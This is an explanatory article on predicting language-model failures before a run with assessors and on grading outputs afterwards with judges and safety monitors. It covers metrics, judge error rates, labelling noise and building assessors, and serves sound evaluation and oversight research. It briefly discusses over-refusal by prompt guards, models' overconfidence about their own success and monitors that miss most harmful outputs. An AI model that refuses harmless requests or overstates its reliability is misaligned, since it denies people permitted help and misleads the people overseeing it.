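# Predicting language-model failures before a run and judging outputs after it

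## The two points at which a failure can be caught

A language model takes in text and generates a reply. An agent is a language model that also acts, for instance by running commands or editing files. Both fail often enough that the people who deploy them want a check, which can come before a run or after it. The *subject system*, or subject, is the model or agent being checked. A *failure* is any outcome that breaks the stated criterion, such as a wrong answer or an unsafe response. An *assessor* reads only the input and estimates, before the subject runs, the probability that the subject will succeed or behave safely on it. A *judge* is a model or program that grades an output the subject has already produced. A judge that runs continuously in deployment is usually called a *monitor*.

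Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant for the highest safe daily dose of a drug for a child who weighs 18 kilograms. Before the assistant runs, an assessor estimates the risk of failure from the question and from what it has learned from the assistant's results on similar questions. If it puts the risk at, say, 35%, the hospital's system can still refuse the question, send it to a more reliable model or call in a human. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, lists these options for such inputs.

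The system can instead let the question through. The subject writes "900 milligrams", and before the pharmacist sees the figure, a judge can check it against the formulary and redo the multiplication by weight. If there is an error, the system can withhold the answer, have the subject generate another one, or correct the number. It cannot recover the money spent on the run or the seconds the pharmacist spent waiting. After the answer has been delivered, a check can only help deal with the consequences of an error.

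### With and without the output

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formally distinguishes two kinds of predictor by whether they use the system's output. Both estimate a "validity indicator" V, which is any measure of how good the outcome was, such as whether it was correct or safe. An *anticipative* predictor, such as an assessor, estimates p(V | i, s, u), the probability of each value of V given the instance i (here, the request), the system s and the user u. A *reactive* predictor, such as a judge, also uses the output o, so it estimates p(V | i, o, s, u).

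Neither a predictor used before the run nor a judge used after it has to solve the original task. For the dose question, an assessor can estimate the chance of failure without working out the dose, as long as it has learned that the model gets weight-based doses wrong about a third of the time.

The paper describes deciding after seeing the output as easier, especially for safety, but says it may be unsuitable because of the kind of system, its costs or privacy. In one of its examples, passengers in a self-driving car about to set off into the mountains in fog want to know beforehand whether they will arrive. Reactive prediction also requires the system to produce its output first, so it can't avoid the cost of doing so. Pacchiardi and colleagues give another reason for keeping outputs from assessors. A model that learns from human approval can learn to sound right, and an assessor that never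 reads the answer can't be swayed by how it sounds.

For an ideal predictor, judging an output after a run is at least as easy as predicting failure before it, because the predictor can ignore any information it does not need. Whether this holds for the judges people actually build has to be tested, and the evidence is less clear.

### From the reject option to the assessor

The idea of letting a model decline to answer long predates language models. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when abstaining has a lower expected penalty than answering. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives yes the probability p, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and abstaining carries a penalty of c, which is less than a half. The expected penalty is 1 − p for saying yes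 and p for saying no, so abstaining is the best choice whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier answers only when p is above 0.8 or below 0.2.

The classifier has to run before p is available. Hendrickx and colleagues call this arrangement a dependent rejector, because the decision to abstain uses the predictor's output. They contrast it with a separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the predictor and uses no information about it. The predictor doesn't have to run on inputs the filter rejects, but the filter can usually detect only novelty, meaning inputs unlike the training data. It can't identify ordinary inputs on which the predictor does badly.

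Like the filter, an assessor acts before the run, but it has also learned from test results how systems perform. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed it in *Training on the Test Set* as a conditional probability estimator that takes a profile of a system and a description of a new problem and returns a distribution over scores. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. An assessor is trained on *evaluation records*, each of which stores a subject, an input and a score. Most organisations that test their models produce thousands of these records but use them only to calculate an average accuracy.

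In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues built the first assessor for language models and called the result an "anticipative reject option". They objected that when the classical reject option is triggered, a human still has to do the task and the operator has also paid for a useless run. Later work, including *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), keeps the same definition of an assessor as an external model that predicts a system's success on individual tasks without running it. An assessor may serve one system or many.

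### Why a prompt guard is not an assessor

Many deployed systems already check the input before the model runs, usually with a *prompt guard*, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Unlike a prediction of whether a particular model will fail, this label does not depend on which model will answer.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two prediction targets. The *prompt label* records whether a prompt requests something malicious, and the *interaction label* records whether a particular model's response to that prompt was harmful. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, one model may decline while another starts listing steps. The prompt label is the same in both cases, but the interaction labels differ. A prompt guard estimates the prompt label.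 A safety assessor reads the same text but estimates the interaction label, so it has to take into account which model is responding.

Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The prompt's label and the response's label agreed in 50.46% of the pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 509 of all the prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful response from any model. Part of that gap arises because two of the four prompt collections use the label for prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions) rather than for requests for harm. The variation between models is more telling because it does not depend on the prompt labels. Of the 509 prompts, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model and only 18 drew one from all seven.

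So a prompt guard that tries to prevent every failure must be strict enough for the weakest model it might protect. This leads to *over-refusal*, which means blocking or refusing a request that would have been harmless to answer. An operator may not much mind losing requests that the subject would have declined anyway. A prompt guard is also convenient because it needs no evaluation records and does not go out of date when the subject changes. But it does not help with wrong answers, because any sensible guard will allow an innocent question like the pharmacist's.

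The distinction depends on what a classifier estimates, so the same model can work at both points. *WildGuard* (2024) is a single moderation model for three tasks: detecting whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It works as a prompt guard in the first task and as a judge in the other two.

### Scoring a check on ten cases

The same measures apply to assessors and judges. For example, suppose an operator has ten requests, with risk scores invented for illustration, and flags every request that scores 0.5 or above.

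| Case | Estimated risk of failure | Outcome | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | failure | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | failure | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | success | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | success | yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | failure | no |
| 6 | 0.3 | success | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | success | no |
| 8 | 0.2 | success | no |
| 9 | 0.1 | success | no |
| 10 | 0.1 | success | no |

*Recall* is the share of failures that the check flags, here two of three, or 0.67. *Precision* is the share of flags that are failures, here two of four, or 0.50. Papers often combine the two into *F1*, their harmonic mean, which is 0.57 here. The *false-positive rate* is the share of successes that the check flags, here two of seven, or 0.29. All four depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises recall to 1 and precision to 0.6, so 0.5 was a poor choice for this check.

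Two other measures depend on the ranking and not on the threshold. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. The failure scores higher in 19 of the table's 21 such pairs (case 5 ranks below cases 3 and 4), which gives 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5. *AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the riskiest case and average the precision at each failure. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which average 0.87. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about the failure rate, here 0.3.

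That last property makes AUPRC suitable for rare failures. Suppose this check kept the same recall and false-positive rate, but failures fell to 3.66% of cases, the share of harmful pairs in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues. Its precision would drop to about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve flags would be false alarms, while its AUROC could stay the same. In their experiments, one classifier trained on prompts with responses but tested on prompts alone caught 85% of the harmful cases. Its precision was only 7%, and its AUPRC was 0.052, barely above chance.

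The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better. The predictions in the table score 0.145, while predicting 0.3 every time would score 0.21. A score of zero is often impossible, because a subject that samples its answers at random may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that the scale of the score changes with the failure rate, which makes it awkward for comparing assessors of different subjects.

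*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The four flagged cases have an average predicted risk of 0.75, but only half of them failed, so this check overstates the risk of the highest-scoring cases. Halving every score in the table would leave the ranking unchanged, and therefore AUROC and AUPRC too, but no score would reach 0.5 and recall would fall to zero. Anyone who sets a threshold from the losses assigned to different outcomes, as in Chow's rule, needs calibrated probabilities.

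### Between the two points

Many checks use more than the input but less than the finished output. For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) covers the whole range with one formula. At step t, the agent's confidence should track P(Y = 1 | h_t), where Y is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and h_t is the history so far (the prompt, actions and environment feedback). Before the first action, the history is only the prompt and the estimate is anticipative, and by the end the history contains the entire run.

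The easiest check is to ask the model to predict its own success. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) tests this both before and after an answer is proposed. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate beforehand that it knows the answer, and P(True) is its estimate that a proposed answer is right. Models did well on both, though P(IK) lost calibration on new tasks. This was an early case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a check was built on and those it is later used on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. In *Blind Spots* (2026), where models saw only the description of a computer-terminal task, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 41 percentage points for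 the models it names. Such forecasts are more useful for ranking tasks by likely success than for estimating the actual chance of success.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether success is easier to judge after a run than before it. Three frontier models of the time forecast success on 100 coding tasks, once from the task and the repository and once after reading the finished patch. The early forecast had the higher AUROC for all three: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, these differences are not statistically significant, but the models did no better after reading the patch, even though it gave them more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer less critical, and prompting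 Claude to look for bugs raised the AUROC of its later forecast from 0.55 to 0.64. The reviewers had read-only access, so the results don't show how well judges that can run the tests would do.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the subject's internal activations as input instead of text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took the activations after the subject had processed a question and before it generated any tokens. This still counts as anticipative under the rules of Pacchiardi and colleagues, who bar outputs but allow activations on the input. However, the subject has to process the prompt, and the builder needs access to its internals. The signal can also weaken when the subject does much of its reasoning after that point. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that the AUROC of a linear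 probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as one model reasoned for longer, though a small neural network on the same activations still reached 0.76.

A check can also run slightly later, on the beginning of the response. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the activations just after the first token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. They kept only responses on which three judge models agreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on partial text. It needed on average the first 18% of a response to come close to the performance of a check on the whole. The guards in Mishra and colleagues were trained only on complete responses, but still reached roughly 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC after 30% of the text. Stopping the response at this stage avoids most of the run, but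 a user reading along may already have seen harmful text unless the system holds back the opening until the first check is done.

An agent's output and its effect are separate events, so a check can run between them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) checks a shell command after the agent writes it and before the computer runs it. This check is formally reactive because it reads an output, but it happens before the command can change any files. Checking at this point is useful because some failures are silent. If an agent replaces lines 40–52 of a file whose contents have since shifted by one line, it will overwrite the wrong code and report success, and later tests may never cover the damaged part. Althoubi's program for shell commands caught 95.8% of invalid commands at a false-positive rate of 10.0%, without calling a second model. It checks only whether a command is well formed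 and uses programs and options that exist, so it would allow a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

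## Defining failure and labelling the cases

The definition of failure limits what any check can catch, including Althoubi's. In the pharmacist's case, the hospital could count only a wrong number of milligrams as a failure, or it could also count an answer that omits a warning about other medicines containing the same drug. An assessor trained under the narrow definition may predict wrong doses very well, but it can't learn which questions lead to missing warnings. A judge instructed to use the narrow definition will accept answers that omit the warning.

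Much of the difficulty in labelling comes from borderline outputs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected 20 responses from each of four models to each of 876 harmful prompts, and used a language model to sort them into refusals, partial help and full compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts drew responses with more than one label. This fell to 17.8% when partial help was counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), changing a judge's instruction from a strict to a lenient reading flipped 32 of 114 labels. Most flipped because one dataset records whether a passage is relevant to a question, which is broader than whether the passage answers it.

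What counts as a failure depends on the use. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) does not count gibberish as a failure, which makes sense in a study of harmful responses but would not suit the pharmacist. Before labelling starts, it is best to write down how to label cases such as gibberish, partial answers and answers that hit a length limit. Keeping the outputs as well as the labels lets the operator apply a new definition later without repeating the runs.

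### Where the labels come from

| Source | Suits | Cost | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with an answer key | Questions with one short correct answer | Almost nothing per output | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected format |
| Unit tests | Code that a computer can run | Writing the tests and running them in isolation | Accepts wrong code that the tests miss |
| Human raters | Open-ended, specialist or borderline outputs | The most money and time | Raters disagree |
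| Language model as judge | Open-ended outputs in large numbers | A model call per output, plus human labels to measure its errors | Repeats the same kinds of mistake |

One dataset can mix labels from these sources. *LLM Router* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should answer a question, used exact match for one benchmark, a GPT-4o judge for another and code execution for a third, then reduced every result to correct or incorrect. Storing the label's source with each record helps, because a fault found later in one source then doesn't cast doubt on all the data.

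Even exact match involves choices, such as the token limit and how to count responses with no readable answer. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four Gemma 4 models on 51,689 queries. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 256-token limit cut off 65% of responses. For the smallest model, the parser found no answer letter in 12.4% of responses. The model's accuracy was 53.2% with those responses left out, and would be about 47% if they counted as failures.

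Human raters can label outputs that no answer key covers, but their labels are noisy too. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 responses on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only 56% of them, though they were within one point on 95%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human grades inherit such inconsistencies. Human labelling is also too slow for very large datasets. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used two judges to label more than 7.1 million responses. At one minute per response, a person working full time would need about 60 years to label them all once.

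### What a judge's errors do to an assessor

An assessor trained on a judge's grades learns to predict those grades, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose 360 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Judge labels harmful | Judge labels harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| Actually harmless | 482 | 9,158 | 9,640 |
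| Total | 806 | 9,194 | 10,000 |

About 60% of the "harmful" labels are wrong (482 of 806), even though the judge is right about 94.8% of all outputs. The share of wrong labels rises as failures become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of items break a rule, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong.

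*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula that links the two failure rates:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Here TPR is the judge's recall and FPR its false-positive rate. In the example, the measured rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.036, or 8.06%, more than twice the true rate of 3.6%. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every prompt, the formula also holds for each prompt's failure probability. An assessor that learned these labels perfectly would then predict a 5% risk for a prompt that never leads to harm and 90% for one that always does. It would overstate risks below one in three and understate those above.

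Labelling errors that occur at a constant rate within each class would not change the ranking of prompts, because the measured failure rate rises with the true one. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves that, under such errors, optimising AUROC on the noisy labels is consistent with optimising it on clean labels. The errors therefore damage an assessor's calibration but, with enough data, not its ranking.

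Real judges make more errors on some kinds of input than on others, which makes the ranking less accurate too. Garg and Sagtani's judge graded the largest Gemma model correct on 58.3% of MMLU questions and 88.8% of questions in MedQA, a medical test. Exact match against the answer key gave 82.1% and 83.3%. An assessor trained on the judge's grades would therefore predict that the model is far more reliable on medical questions than on general ones, although by the answer key it is about equally reliable on both. Garg and Sagtani attribute the gap partly to the judge's bias towards well-structured reasoning and partly to the cut-off responses. They also trained routers on the judge's grades, but because the labels were imbalanced, these almost always chose the smallest model, even when the labels were shuffled. The study therefore shows how a judge distorts labels, but not how much this would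 harm a working router's performance.

If the operator knows the judge's recall and false-positive rate, it can invert the formula to recover the overall failure rate. In the example, (0.0806 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 3.6%. Estimating the two rates takes a sample of outputs with human labels. The correction doesn't identify the 482 outputs that the judge wrongly flagged. People can find those by reviewing all 806 flagged outputs, which is 8% of the work of labelling everything, but they would not find the 36 failures that the judge missed.

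Such a review does little good if the judge misses most failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-transaction agents caught only about 18–22% of the kinds of defect people had found, and it reported no defects in one set of conversations. With recall that low, a reported rate of zero is almost no evidence of the true rate, so people also have to check a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

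### How far judges agree with people and with each other

Raw agreement is a poor measure of label quality when failures are rare. In the example above, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 96.4% of the time, more often than the judge that catches 90% of the harm. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge that catches 90% of the harm scores 0.53, and the one that never flags anything scores 0.

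In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) started with 37 general-purpose models and five judge prompts, and tested them on 534 cases in eight categories, such as illegal activity and truthfulness. One person had labelled all the cases. The best combination, GPT-4o with a step-by-step reasoning prompt, reached an F1 of 0.96. The 12 models that got through the first rounds gave stable verdicts, with at least 95.5% agreement over five repeated runs. Five models built for judging or filtering did worse on average than a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters.

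These are good results, but the datasets contained similar numbers of good and bad outputs. An F1 of 0.96 on balanced data could mean, for example, 96% recall with a 4% false-positive rate. If only 3.6% of outputs were harmful, fewer than half of the outputs that judge flagged would be harmful. With a single annotator, no one can tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

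When several people label the same cases, their agreement with each other gives a fairer standard for the judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), raters decided whether a response showed one named violation. The judge agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts looked for harm in mental-health counselling. Raw agreement was 78–87%, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39.

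Judges also err in different directions. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge labelling 900 texts for hate speech flagged 58 that people had cleared and missed 19 that people had marked as hate. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models that checked feedback on students' programs accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. An assessor trained on the first judge's labels would tend to overstate risk, and one trained on the second group's labels would badly understate it.

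Comparing the labels of two model judges costs less than hiring human annotators. Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 open-weight models on four safety benchmarks and had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B label each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, with a kappa of 0.847, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of cases and the Qwen judge in 1.12%.

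The judges mostly disagreed about responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help. Their instructions defined unsafe compliance as generating, agreeing with or assisting in harmful content, but had no rule for a response that warns the user and then helps a little. Refusals are easier to recognise. One researcher checked 50 disputed cases and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These counts overlap, and the researcher could agree with both judges on a disputed case only if some labels were merged for the check, so it doesn't settle which judge is better on harm.

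Larsen also compared two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, on about 35,000 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of the responses, mostly plain refusals, but of the 2,915 that Claude labelled as full compliance, Llama gave the same label to only 1,417.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. When judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong or the definition of failure must be unclear, so those are the cases to send to people first.

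### Why one output is a noisy label

Most evaluation records contain one output per prompt, but a model that samples its answers has a probability of failure on each prompt. If that probability is 10%, a single run gives the label "success" 90% of the time, and five runs show no failure 59% of the time.

Broadwater and Broadwater ran Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety prompts, five times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The overall failure rate hardly changed, from 7.50% with five runs to 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. A few samples per prompt can therefore be enough to estimate a model's average failure rate but still miss about half of the prompts on which it sometimes fails.

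With enough samples, even apparently safe models fail on many prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. It responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, and to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples per request. However, the share of samples that fail is a better label than whether any sample fails, because a single error by the judge can mark a safe prompt as a failure. If a judge has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, a perfectly safe prompt has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples.

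The number of samples needed depends partly on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one response matched the majority label of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, while the majority of three matched it 95.1% of the time and the majority of ten 97.8%. These figures pool four temperatures. At temperature 0, a single response matched the majority label of five 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. However, a majority label doesn't show that a prompt led to harm in 4 of 20 runs, and an assessor should learn to predict that 20% risk.

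Sampling noise harms training less than a judge's bias does, because the noise averages out. A prompt with a 10% failure probability gets the label "failure" in about one run out of ten, so an assessor that learns from many similar prompts can still arrive at 10%. Broadwater and Broadwater relied on this when they trained a classifier on the individual outcomes of the five-run test and used it to rank the prompts that had not failed in those runs. The riskiest tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that failed in the longer test, compared with 10% for a random tenth. However, the same judge labelled both tests and agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 responses, so the classifier may have partly predicted the judge's errors.

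For training, a fixed budget is often better used on new prompts than on repeated runs of the same prompts. Repeats matter more in the test set, where they show whether a prompt with a predicted risk of 10% fails about 10% of the time.

### Choosing what the assessor should predict

Some outcomes are graded, such as the size of a numerical error. For these, an assessor can be trained on the measure the operator cares about, or on a different measure, a *proxy*, with its predictions converted afterwards. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) compared the two approaches in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* They used 20 tabular datasets, half for predicting numbers and half for classification, with 255 model configurations on each. No example used to test an assessor appeared in its training data, even paired with a different configuration. They scored each assessor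 on how well it ranked cases by the size of the loss.

The best proxy for squared error was a logistic loss, which levels off for large errors. With XGBoost, a common type of assessor that combines many decision trees, the proxy had eight more wins than losses over ten datasets. An error ten times the average counts 100 times as much as an average one under squared error, but only twice as much under the logistic loss. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that very large errors are mostly noise, so giving them less weight improves the assessor. In classification, the logarithmic score was a good proxy for two other common scores.

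Assessors trained on signed errors, which also record whether the model guessed too high or too low, were worse at predicting the size of the error than assessors trained on the size alone. If a model is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the average signed error is zero, so dropping the sign afterwards gives a predicted error of zero instead of 10.

These experiments did not include language models. The result is more relevant to graded outcomes, such as a severity score or the share of unit tests passed, than to pass-or-fail labels, because rescaling a two-valued label only produces another two-valued label. For graded outcomes, a proxy that limits the influence of extreme cases is worth trying. The comparison measured only ranking, so an operator who needs probabilities or expected losses should check the calibration of the converted predictions separately.

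## Building an assessor that reads only the input

Once an operator has labels and has chosen what to predict, they can build an assessor as an ordinary prediction model. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes the simplest kind, which uses a standard method such as logistic regression or XGBoost to estimate the chance of a correct response from features of the task. The operator needs to take more care than usual to use only features available before the subject runs, and to account for the same question appearing in the records many times, once for each subject that answered it.

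Building an assessor takes six steps: collect evaluation records, choose features, split the records, train the assessor, calibrate its predictions and set a threshold. Zhou and colleagues built the first language-model assessor in 2022 using all of these steps except calibration, and their choices still make a good worked example.

### From records to a threshold

Zhou and colleagues reused the results of two earlier evaluations of language models on data wrangling, which means converting data into a standard format, for instance shortening the date "24-07-22" to "22". The results covered 119 data-wrangling tasks, four sizes of GPT-3, and 22 models from Google's BIG-G family, ranging from 2 million to 128 billion parameters. Each prompt included up to ten solved examples for GPT-3 and up to three for BIG-G. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

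Records should come from the same task the assessor will screen. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied greatly even between tasks defined on the same dataset, and that broad expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. A hospital that wants to screen dosing questions therefore needs records of dosing questions, since results from a general medical exam are a poor substitute.

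Zhou and colleagues used features of both the system and the input. For the system, they recorded its identity, architecture and number of parameters. For the input, they recorded the number of solved examples and 54 yes-or-no properties of the text that simple pattern matching can extract, such as whether it contains digits or starts with one. They computed all 54 for every string in the prompt. A prompt with two solved examples has five strings (two inputs, two outputs and the new question), so it has 270 text features. Most logs also contain the length of the response and the time it took. These may predict failure well, but an assessor can't use them because they don't exist until the system has run.

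Mistakes are easiest to make when splitting the records into training and test sets. Suppose the training set includes a failure by Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, on a certain date. If the test set contains a smaller model's result on the same date, the assessor can do well by memorizing that the date was hard, which won't help with a date it has never seen. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept all results for an instance on the same side of the split, whichever model produced them and however many examples the prompt contained. This gave about 194,000 records for training and 38,000 for testing. It makes sense to keep near-copies together too, such as questions from ten pharmacists who ask about the same drug and the same weight in different words.

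The assessor was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. Flexible models like this can learn implausible patterns. *Beyond the high score* gives the example of an assessor that predicts success on tasks with low and high demands but failure on those in between. Plotting predicted success against an obvious measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a dose calculation, will usually reveal such patterns.

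A trained assessor's raw scores are not always good probabilities. Calibration corrects them using records that the assessor has not seen. If 5% of the cases with a raw score of about 2% turn out to be successes, calibration changes the prediction for such cases to 5%. *Isotonic regression* does this for all scores at once by fitting a curve that never falls as the raw score rises, so it leaves the ranking almost unchanged.

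The losses then determine the threshold, as in Chow's rule. If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as sending a question to a human, the hospital should divert every question with a failure risk above 1 in 20. This threshold doesn't account for the price of the run.

### What the first assessor caught

On the GPT-3 test records, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.916, slightly below the 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence (the probability the model assigned to its output). Getting that confidence requires running GPT-3, whereas the assessor needs only about 1,400 comparisons between numbers.

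The Brier scores were further apart, at 0.135 for the assessor and 0.110 for GPT-3. A Brier score is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which depends on how well the predictions separate failures from successes. The calibration loss was 0.024 for the assessor and 0.005 for GPT-3, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. Zhou and colleagues suggest using isotonic regression to correct this.

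They then tried a strict rule, which rejects an input only if the assessor puts its chance of success below 1%.

| | GPT-3 failed | GPT-3 succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 | 5,340 |
| Passed | 6,004 | 13,481 | 19,485 |
| Total | 11,118 | 13,707 | 24,825 |

The rule caught 46% of the failures (5,114 of 11,118) with a precision of 96% (5,114 of 5,340), and it lost 1.6% of the correct answers. The four counts behind these rates add up to 24,825, while the paper's text gives 24,604 test instances, but the difference is under 1% and too small to matter for them. The rule avoided only about a fifth of the runs, so Pacchiardi and colleagues' later summary that it almost halved both errors and computation is fair only for the errors.

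The assessor's lowest estimates of success were also too low. If they had been accurate, at most 53 of the 5,340 rejected inputs would have been successes, but 226 (4.2%) were. An operator who had derived the 1% threshold from losses would have discarded correct answers at more than four times the intended rate.

The test also pooled some easy contrasts, which makes the AUROC of 0.916 less impressive. Davinci got 56% of the problems right with one solved example and almost 90% with ten, so an assessor can rank many cases correctly just by counting the examples in the prompt. Differences between models helped too. Without the system's identity or its number of parameters, the AUROC fell from about 0.91 to about 0.87. Every version that Zhou and colleagues tested included the 54 text features, so their results don't show how well an assessor would have done with only the model and the number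 of examples. An operator with one subject and one prompt format has none of these contrasts.

### The accuracy-rejection curve

A single threshold gives only one trade-off between the inputs an operator turns away and the errors that remain. To show all of them, Pacchiardi and colleagues use an *accuracy-rejection curve*. It plots the subject's accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs rejected, starting with the riskiest. Zhou and colleagues' rule is one point on such a curve: rejecting 21.5% of the inputs raised GPT-3's accuracy on the rest from 55% to 69%. The ten invented cases used earlier to explain recall and precision give these points:

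| Cases rejected | Successes among the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 1 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 4 | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Accuracy dips at three and four rejections because those two cases were successes with high risk scores.

The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of inputs that the operator can accept while keeping errors within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the operator can accept eight of the ten cases at a tolerance of 20%, so the region is 80%. At a tolerance of 10%, it shrinks to 50%. The measure deliberately combines the quality of the subject and the assessor, so a subject that always fails has an empty region even though it is perfectly predictable.

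The calculation can easily overstate the size of the region because it picks the best threshold after the outcomes are known. Choosing the threshold on one set of records and measuring the error rate on another is safer. Strict tolerances also require a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted inputs fail, an operator needs about 300 accepted test cases with no failures.

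Pacchiardi and colleagues built assessors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They converted the questions into numbers in four ways, from counts of short word sequences to *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used three classifiers with each, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. Most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Winkler's score rescales the Brier score so that always predicting the model's average accuracy earns 0 and perfect prediction earns 1. The best assessor scored about 0.15 on this scale. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors performed worse than these simple classifiers.

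At a tolerance of 20%, the best pairs still had a fairly large predictably valid region, which was not hard to achieve because the most accurate model got 75% of the questions right. The region was much smaller at 10% and 5%, and close to zero for every pair at stricter tolerances. A perfect assessor for a model with 75% accuracy could accept 94% of the questions at a tolerance of 20% and 79% at 5%, so most of the loss occurs because the assessors could not find the failures.

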